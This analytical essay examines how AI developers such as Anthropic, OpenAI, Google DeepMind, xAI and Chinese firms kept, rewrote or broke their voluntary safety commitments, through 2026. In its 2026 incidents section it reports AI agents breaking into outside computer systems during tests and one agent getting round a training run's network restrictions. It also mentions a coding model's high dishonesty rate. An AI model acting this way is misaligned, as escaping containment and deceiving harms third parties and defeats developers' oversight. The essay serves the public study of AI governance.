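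Outsiders have hardly any record to compare for commitments they can't observe. The Institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this, and the Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful. The White House study found public evidence of weight protection for only five companies. So the correlation between capability and safety scores does little to help outsiders judge security promises, which they have to take on trust.

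A company can also rank high and still perform poorly. The best company in the Index got a C+, and no company scored above a D+ for existential safety. The reviewers found that hardly any company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI tied for the highest grade in risk assessment, but disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

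Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the Index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The changes over time support that reading better than the ranking does. The leading developers still do more for safety than their weaker rivals, but several of them now promise less than they used to.

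## What happened to the commitments as models became more capable?

A company's overall safety grade can hide what happened to any single promise. Tracing each promise from its original wording shows whether the company stood by it once better models made it harder to keep. The company may have kept it, broken it, rewritten it before it came due, or worded it too vaguely for anyone to judge.

The leading developers have clearly broken few of their safety commitments but have rewritten more of them, sometimes shortly before the old wording might have restricted what they could do.

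### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find within four years a way of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. Ten months later, about six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received that share.

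Whether this broke the pledge depends on which part of the announcement one reads. The opening lines tie the computing power closely to the new team, but further down OpenAI spread it over four years and said it expected "many teams to contribute". That wording set no minimum for any one year, so OpenAI could have given the team very little at first and still claimed to be on course. The pledge was also based only on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7 per cent of it.

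If Fortune's sources are right, the team did not get what the announcement led people, including the researchers OpenAI was using it to recruit, to expect. But the announcement was worded too loosely for an outsider to prove a breach before July 2027.

### How Anthropic promised to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was much more precise. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required its own security measures and safeguards against misuse.

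Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.) It aimed to set the tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next test without becoming dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the security required for the next level was not ready, Anthropic had to stop training.

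In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies. It wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" the rules and that the commitment to pause was perhaps their most notable aspect.

A year later Anthropic checked its own compliance and reported some lapses. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. These breaches were minor, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic chose to report them.

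Anthropic relaxed several of the same rules at the time. It extended the longest gap allowed between tests from three months to six and stopped requiring a sixfold margin. Its reasons were plausible. The three-month schedule had led to rushed work, and nobody could measure the margin with much confidence. In March 2025 it also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below.

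The central promise lasted longer. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment nine months later.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safety work falls behind | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two situations that depend on rivals |
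| If rivals' models are dangerous | That "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous too | Anthropic has recommendations for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Exceptions | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | None needed, since the promise is already conditional |
| Preparing for a pause | "We will manage our plans and finances to support a pause" | No equivalent |

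The two situations concern what Anthropic calls highly capable models, which could double the pace of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

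If a single close rival has weak safeguards, neither duty applies. That could easily happen, since xAI got a failing grade for safety while it was among the leading developers. Anthropic would also judge for itself how large its lead was and how careful its rivals were.

The first duty addresses part of the power shift problem, because it applies when Anthropic is furthest ahead and would find it easiest to ignore everyone else. This promise to be careful when ahead is useful, but it would be more useful if someone other than Anthropic decided when the company was ahead.

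### The pressure to find that models were safe

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its policy. His essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is the fullest account of why the policy changed.

According to Karnofsky, the problem was the levels above 3. Most people read the old policy as requiring Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves once the models could, for example, seriously help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or limiting the company's work so severely that it amounted to a pause.

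Whoever assessed a new model therefore knew that finding it had crossed the line could do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky thought such a finding would bring the public little benefit, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

This admission is more credible because it is unflattering to Anthropic. It means that a pause commitment can weaken the tests that are supposed to trigger it. A developer has more reason not to find a danger when the penalty for finding one is greater, and this incentive grows as capability progress brings models closer to the threshold for a pause.

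There are signs that it was getting harder to judge whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it published the new policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case about the risks and how it had dealt with them, but would not have triggered an automatic pause. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

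Karnofsky's second argument concerns pausing in a "grey zone", where a developer can no longer show that a risk is low but can't show that it is high either. He thinks a company that stopped work at that point would seem to be raising a false alarm, and some of its rivals would see an opportunity rather than a warning. Anthropic entered the grey zone in May 2025, when it decided it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months and one large randomised trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

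In its official case, Anthropic puts more weight on the danger of pausing alone while less careful rivals continue. It acknowledged that it had never faced this situation, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky preferred to change the policy openly and early rather than keep the old promise and wait to see whether Anthropic needed an exception. Waiting would have left staff with two incompatible plans to follow. He also expected that invoking the exception would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

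### The critics' answer

Many people who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought Anthropic had gone back on its word. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, so that it could not give in to temptation later. This commenter thought that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed to anything. Another thought people had made career decisions because of the promise.

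Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a lot, and that he had earlier written about voluntary commitments as a step towards regulation, with escape clauses in case rivals refused to join. He accepted that the complaints were probably partly true, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. His critics answered that if the policy depended on what rivals did, that condition could have been written into it.

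The 2023 documents mostly support the critics on this point. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The clearest such warning in the first version of the policy is a clause on extreme emergencies, a much narrower case than ordinary competition. In that version, Anthropic also warned against a "race to the bottom" and refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. But it also set out a procedure for changing the policy with the board's approval. Based on the published record, Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause rather than breaking it, because it had not declared that any model had crossed a capability threshold without the required safeguards.

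The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* distinguishes whether Anthropic broke its promises from whether it benefited from people's reactions to them. This distinction is useful because a company can follow its amendment procedure exactly and still have gained staff, goodwill or influence from a promise it later withdraws.

Critics also dispute how helpless Anthropic was. Karnofsky treats the lack of political support for slowing AI as something the company must accept. One commenter argued that developers help create that support, and that if competition is forcing Anthropic to abandon useful protections, it should say so as loudly as possible. Karnofsky does write that the world "can't leave this up to the companies", but another reader complained that he had buried the remark two-thirds of the way through a long essay. A defender of the company replied that the new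 policy's public risk reports and industry-wide recommendations were meant to build support for regulation.

Some readers were suspicious of the motives behind the change. One pointed out that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to become extremely rich if Anthropic sold shares to the public. That financial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone else check them.

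Outsiders can infer little about Anthropic's intentions from the rewrite. Karnofsky argues that a sincere company should drop a badly designed pause commitment, and that a company that made one only to look good would abandon it once it began to hurt the business. If he is right, both kinds of company would be about equally likely to rewrite the commitment. The larger loss is that nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise with rivals close behind.

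In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). They reasoned that the investors and suppliers who pay for enormous training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Karnofsky gives a less cynical reason for the same outcome, but he hardly mentions investors, so we can't tell from his account how much they mattered.

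### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had made part of its own policy conditional ten months earlier, when the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework added a clause that lets it lower its requirements in response to a rival's dangerous release. Anthropic had explicitly rejected that kind of reasoning in 2023.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the company to rigorously confirm that the risks have changed before it adjusts its safety requirements, to announce any adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival that prompted it. These are serious limits on paper, and outsiders would at least find out about a change. But if each developer were allowed to keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the next most protective developer, standards could still fall a long way in small steps.

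Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, objected to the clause, and that the same revision changed tests of whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy from mandatory to voluntary. Studies had by then found chatbots to be highly persuasive, although Fortune noted that this isn't necessarily dangerous. In one study, they talked people out of believing conspiracy theories. OpenAI made the revision publicly, and also promised a new kind of report with more detail about how it would design strong safeguards.

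A later dispute is harder to classify. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher, whose Midas Project monitors companies' safety policies, said that rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company argued that its framework was ambiguous, and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability.

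Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and found no ambiguity, which would mean OpenAI broke the commitment. If OpenAI is right, the commitment depended on an ability that the company could not properly measure, which is hardly more reassuring. No independent body could settle the dispute before the model went on sale.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is less evidence about pause commitments at Google DeepMind and Meta, and it comes mainly from the AI Safety Index reviewers, who found that both companies had weakened or dropped theirs. Axios quotes the panel as calling the changes "moving the goalposts", but also notes that several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so their description deserves some caution.

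Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In the dispute over this release, Google first told the Midas Project that it was relying on its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, because Deep Think ran on that model. It then added that its further tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation, which made Gallagher suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

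Google may have kept its promise to evaluate the update if it ran the further tests before the launch. Outsiders could not check this because they had only a spokesperson's assurance.

xAI comes closest to a clear breach, and its framework was precise enough to make this visible. The company published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its deadline, with a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. By Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9 per cent, one week later. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

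The exemption for coding is hard to accept because a coding model often acts on a computer with little supervision, where dishonesty could do more damage than in conversation. The episode also shows that precise promises expose the companies that make them to criticism. If xAI had only promised to keep dishonesty acceptably low, it would have been harder to accuse it of breaking its word.

### Keeping promises out of the law's reach

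A developer can choose which of its safety promises are enforceable under California's Senate Bill 53, because it decides what to put in the document that the law covers. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as that document. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The stricter promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so two months later Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause without breaking the law.

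OpenAI has published a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Unlike the legal duties, those extra practices still depend on the company keeping its word.

This arrangement may have an innocent explanation. A company that risks a penalty for every promise has a reason to promise less, so a separate voluntary document may let it be more ambitious. But the law does not enforce the most demanding promises, and where it does apply, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

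### A costly promise that Anthropic kept

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. This is the cautious way to apply a threshold, since Anthropic had not proved that the model was dangerous. The safeguards included the costly classifiers that screen for biological weapons.

The promise seems to have changed what the company did, which is hard to establish from an outside scorecard. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Other staff then had to build them into products, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure the companies reselling Claude used them too. Many of these staff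 had other work to do, but a public goal with a senior official responsible for it got them to cooperate. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The record on the security half of the promise is less clear. Staff disagreed about what level 3 required. Some thought it meant that even a skilled employee with permission to use the model's weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, adopted the easier reading by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against. The old wording had excluded only highly skilled insiders working for a state. Anthropic said that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that misuse by large numbers of ordinary users was the greater concern. That may be correct, but the company made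 the change in the same month the standard came into force.

Anthropic kept the part of the policy that it could meet by working harder, narrowed a part that it might have struggled to meet, and later withdrew the part that would have required it to stop. Karnofsky similarly concludes that promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable. This is sensible advice for a company trying to motivate its staff, but the public most needs a promise to hold when the safeguards can't be ready in time.

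### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from the two leading developers broke into real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills that was supposed to be contained. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly.

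The incidents are evidence about the companies' competence more than their intentions. Neither company wanted its models to attack strangers, but both had built agents skilled enough to get into real systems before having reliable ways to keep them out, and that skill made the gaps in containment matter.

Disclosure was uneven. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July, although the tests went back to April. A long gap can mean that a company was slow to notice or slow to speak, and only the second would count against its honesty. Either delay is a problem for anyone relying on developers to report their own failures.

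### Pausing with and without a promise

In 2026 the companies took several restrictive steps that slowed them down or cost them money. Some of these look like kept promises, but a developer may also hold back because of a recent public incident. The table separates kept promises from reactions to incidents and includes the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 for comparison.

| Action | Did an earlier promise require it? | Did it follow an incident? |
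|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos-class models (February to June 2026) | Apparently not | No |
| OpenAI's two-week pause in one kind of training (August 2026) | Probably in part | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause in some evaluations and training environments (summer 2026) | Apparently not | Yes |
| OpenAI's wider pause (September 2026) | Possibly | Yes |
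| OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra (autumn 2026) | Probably | Yes |

Anthropic restricted its Mythos-class models mainly because of what they could do in cyberattacks. None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.0 of its policy concerns cyberattacks, so the company seems to have gone beyond its published rules. The restrictions may be a good sign of its intentions, but they are poor evidence that it keeps promises, because it had not promised to impose them.

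OpenAI may have paused in August because Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, where the company's framework requires a halt, or because it had just learned that its agents had attacked another company. The attack might well have led even a developer with no interest in its promises to pause, if only to reassure customers and regulators. The pause was also short. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, says the company's largest planned training run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI began releasing the model the next week.

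Anthropic gave up its unconditional pause commitment in February, but clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By the end of August it had done so, stopping external cybersecurity evaluations and suspending its riskier training environments for several weeks. A developer may therefore pause even without a promise to do so. But these measures covered only part of Anthropic's work, and the company was responding to failures it had already had to disclose. OpenAI was also holding back some training that month, which would have made it easier for Anthropic to slow down without falling behind.

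OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got round the network restrictions on a training run. The company announced that it was pausing other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause was broad and probably expensive, but it was a response to a second containment failure within three months.

Of OpenAI's actions, its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that it keeps its safety commitments. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, and that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release it in October. A frontier safety framework is meant to stop a company from releasing a finished model that fails a safety test. The timing weakens the evidence somewhat, because OpenAI was under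 intense scrutiny and another incident might have harmed it more than the delay. Outsiders also know of the failed tests only through the press and the company.

Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. The events of 2026 don't refute him. Companies did pause, but most pauses lasted only weeks, and they were largely responses to incidents rather than to thresholds the companies had set in advance. A promise that takes effect only after something has gone wrong gives the public much less protection than the original frameworks offered.

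OpenAI's September pause seems to be over, at least in part. Outside testers have published results for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which they could hardly have done if the company had kept its most capable systems idle. The model's existence does not show whether OpenAI met its own condition that the additional safeguards be ready before work resumed.

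## Does economic integration make commitments more believable?

Most of the pauses of 2026 followed an incident, so the companies may have been protecting their standing with customers, investors and regulators as much as keeping a promise. Some people would find that reassuring, because a developer doesn't have to be virtuous if the people it does business with will punish it for breaking its word. On this view, the more closely trade, customers, investors or contracts tie an actor to others, the more it has to lose, and the more the public can rely on its promises.

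This argument depends less on trusting anyone's motives than the claim that good engineers keep their promises does. People have been making it about countries for more than a century.

### Trade and war

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the journalist Norman Angell argued that trade and credit had tied the industrial countries together so closely that even the winner of a war between them would end up poorer. Britain and Germany, which traded heavily with each other, went to war four years later. Angell had claimed that war would be unprofitable, not that nobody would start one, so this doesn't refute him. But governments will evidently accept an enormous economic loss when they think enough is at stake.

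Later statistical studies reached conflicting results. Bruce Russett and John Oneal, in *Triangulating Peace* (2001), found that pairs of countries that traded more, relative to the size of their economies, had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri studied the years from 1870 to 1938 and found that very close economic ties went with more disputes. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because countries that expect to stay at peace have more reason to trade. The political scientist Dale Copeland suggests that expectations about future trade matter more than the current amount. A dependent country that expects trade to continue has a reason to keep the peace, while one that expects its partner to cut it off may have a reason to start a conflict before that happens.

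American policy towards China rested partly on the hope that a country that gained so much from open markets would want to uphold the rules behind them. In September 2005 Robert Zoellick, the deputy secretary of state, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system that had helped it grow.

As Yoder argues, a hostile China would also have cooperated while cooperation was making it stronger. China's less cooperative economic policies were hard to interpret too. A country that contributes little to the international order may be planning to overturn it, or may just be letting a richer country pay for it. Britain had the same difficulty in the late nineteenth century, when the United States was a protectionist rising power and nobody could be sure that it would later support open trade.

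### Who is more exposed?

Yoder adds a condition missing from the "responsible stakeholder" hope. Economic ties credibly signal good intentions only if they leave the country seeking trust more exposed than its partner. If the ties favour that country, even a hostile government would choose them, because they would make it richer and give it leverage to use later.

Suppose countries A and B trade with each other, and ending that trade would cost A 20 and B 5. B can then threaten to end it if A breaks a promise, and A has reason to believe the threat. If the numbers were reversed, B would lose four times as much as A by ending trade, so A could break the promise and expect B to put up with it.

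Even a friendly country has good reasons not to become dependent on a stronger trading partner. Ideally, the penalty would fall only on a country that broke its word, as in Patell and Guest's model. A lopsided trading relationship does punish a breach, but the stronger partner can also use it to extract concessions from a country that has kept every promise. Honest countries may therefore refuse to become dependent, so others can learn little about a country's intentions from its refusal.

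The argument has another weakness when applied to companies. Between countries, the partner that can cut off trade is often the one that wants the promise kept. A developer's customers, suppliers and investors can put similar pressure on it, but most of the people whom a catastrophe would hurt have no contract with the developer. Its dependence on these business partners protects the public only if they want it to keep its safety commitments.

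### Why size alone changes little

A developer that cared only about money would keep a promise if

chance of discovery × chance of punishment × loss if punished > cost of keeping the promise

The table applies this to three developers, with invented numbers:

| Developer | Chance of discovery | Chance of punishment | Loss if punished | Expected loss from a breach | Cost of keeping the promise | Keeps it? |
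|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 80% | 10 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Ten times larger | 50% | 80% | 100 | 40 | 30 | Yes |
| Ten times larger, with dependent customers | 50% | 50% | 100 | 25 | 30 | No |

The second developer has ten times as much to lose from a scandal as the first, but a pause would also cost it ten times as much, so its growth makes no difference to the decision. The third developer's customers depend on it so much that they are less likely to leave, so it breaks the promise. Economic integration makes a commitment more believable only if it makes discovery or punishment more likely, or if it raises the loss from a scandal faster than the cost of keeping the promise.

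### What Anthropic has to lose

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and its shares opened about a third above the offer price. OpenAI is still private. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). OpenAI now expects to sell shares in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

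A company worth more than a trillion dollars has a great deal to lose from a scandal, and Anthropic told investors so in its prospectus. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* recounts the company's warning that a serious safety incident could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if a rival's model caused it. But if the whole industry suffers for one developer's failure, the developer at fault bears only part of the damage, and its careful rivals bear some too. This gives every developer a reason to want rules for the others and a weaker reason to be careful itself.

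Anthropic's accounts also give an idea of what a pause would cost. The figures below come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026):

| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.8 billion |
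| Committed purchases and leases, total | $895.4 billion |
| Committed purchases and leases, due within 12 months | $69.8 billion |

A short pause looks affordable for Anthropic. Its cash could have covered the next year's financial commitments almost twice over, even without the roughly $79 billion it expected from the share sale. It would also have kept selling its existing models while it held back new ones.

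A pause lasting years, by contrast, could threaten Anthropic's survival now that it has these contracts. Karnofsky thought that Anthropic's old security rules might have required a pause that long. At the third-quarter rate, the total commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic is counting on rapid growth. It warned investors that its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Slower growth could therefore strain its finances and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

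Amodei argues that money makes Anthropic more reliable. On the day Anthropic went public, he promised that it would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, without bending to business or political pressure. He added that its stronger finances strengthened its resolve, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. The cash does make Anthropic better able to survive a pause of a few months, but the company may not be more willing to pause, because it has promised most of its future revenue to suppliers.

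His pledge is also broader than Anthropic's February policy, which requires a delay only in two situations that depend on rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access) but will not slow down on its own. By his reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The prospectus suggests that Anthropic would keep going until its rivals agreed to stop too, even though the pledge implies that it would stop whenever it had doubts.

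### What shareholders and suppliers can enforce

Anthropic's shareholders have little power over this choice. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can't outvote either. This protects the leaders from investors who might want to remove them, whether for pausing or for breaking a safety commitment.

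Investors can still sell their shares, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would pay less for the stock because Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, doesn't pursue profit alone. A lower price would make raising money more expensive and reduce the wealth of employees who own shares. If investors pay less for a company because it is cautious, the stock market penalises the conduct that it should reward according to the integration argument.

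Selling shares does add one legal constraint, because American investors can sue over materially false statements in a prospectus. But Anthropic's prospectus contains 93 pages of warnings, including one that the company can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. An investor who received that warning would find it hard to claim later that the company promised more. The finance professor Jay Ritter observes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are normal. Companies use them to warn investors about what could go wrong, not to commit to preventing it.

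Anthropic depends heavily on its suppliers, which could severely damage it by withholding computing power. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom provide its infrastructure. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Microsoft, Broadcom, Nvidia and others bought another $26 billion of shares at the time of the listing. If they cut Anthropic off, they would reduce the value of their investments and lose one of the world's largest customers. They also have no obvious reason to want a pause, since a developer that trains fewer models buys fewer chips.

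### Would customers leave?

Customers could have punished both leading developers in July 2026, when the public learned that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent that quarter. Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 70 per cent, driven by a doubling of its sales to businesses. Business customers now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, up from 30 per cent in earlier periods.

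These figures can't show how fast the companies would have grown without the incidents, and a containment failure is not a broken promise. Still, if the incidents drove customers away, many more arrived. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's growth that quarter disappointing, and attributes it partly to models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, customers respond within months when a rival has a better model, so a developer would have to fear losing them during a pause.

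Investors may have been less forgiving. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. They may have been worried about safety, or they may simply have thought the price was too high.

Customers also find it harder to leave a supplier as they build more of their work around its models. Yoder makes a similar point about allies, which can't credibly threaten to abandon a protector if they have nowhere else to go. For now, customers can credibly threaten to leave because two close rivals offer similar models.

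Governments can become dependent in the same way. A defence ministry that relies on a developer's models has a reason to be lenient after a breach, because a ban would disrupt its own work. It may even want the developer to promise less. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon arose because the company insisted on restrictions that its customer didn't want. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic included the Pentagon among the risks it disclosed to investors. A company that loses government work for keeping to its own limits is wrongly punished for honouring its commitments.

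### What Chinese companies promised

Chinese developers have ties of their own, to the state as well as to markets at home and abroad. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to:

- set up safety teams and define "realistic safety risk baselines"
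- test models before releasing or updating them
- protect training data and users' data
- secure the infrastructure that runs their systems
- tell the public about models' abilities, limits and risks
- carry out safety research and share the findings

The text presents such commitments as "key to earning the trust of the global community", so reassuring foreigners was part of the purpose.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the pledge closely resembles the one developers made in Seoul. But the pledge leaves out the most demanding Seoul commitment, which is to stop work on a model that is too dangerous. Its section on testing covers reasoning and performance in fields such as health care and law, but doesn't mention weapons.

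Commentators disagree about whether the companies kept even these promises. AI Frontiers reported that the pledge was renewed and slightly expanded in July 2025, and that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. One critic replied that the document was the alliance's plan for its future work, not a second round for companies to sign, and that earlier that month DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed how they carried out the original commitments.

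If the critic is right, we can't infer anything about DeepSeek's intentions from its missing signature. The disclosures would count slightly in the companies' favour, since transparency was one of their promises. But they are the companies' own accounts, so they have the same weakness as the documents behind OpenAI's high score on the White House commitments.

The Seoul promises are easier to check. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed them had fulfilled them, and described compliance elsewhere as patchy. A year later, the AI Safety Index still found no published framework from China's Z.ai or France's Mistral.

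### What "safety" means in China

A Chinese company could also keep its promise without doing what a foreign reader expects. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, examined standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. They require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, covering 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are first on the list. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the standards.

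The researchers then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two recommended none and praised the government's cultural work instead. A developer that trained its model to do this could sincerely report that it had improved the model's safety. The standards do include some risks that other countries also recognise, so the pledge has some substance, but counting completed tests won't show how many concern catastrophes.

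*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from China's main AI conference that July. Leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as obeying government rules, and loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities.

More hopeful observers point to statements by China's leaders. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements going back to 2017. MIRI is an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, so it has reason to hope for an agreement. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping publicly agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and in July 2026 he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" over AI.

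A government that plans to race ahead can easily make statements like these, and an appeal for joint rules may be most attractive to the country that is behind. The statements could still matter inside China, because if developers mostly follow official rules, as Graylin and colleagues found, a change in government demands could quickly alter their behaviour. In September the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology. It also reported Z.ai's decision to release its GLM-5.3 model in stages. A staged release is better evidence than a speech because it delays the product, although the company may have had commercial reasons for it.

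### Does China depend on anyone who could hold it to its word?

According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese developers still train their strongest models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad, and earn a growing share of their revenue outside China. Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind. China depends on this trade more than the United States does, which seems to meet Yoder's condition.

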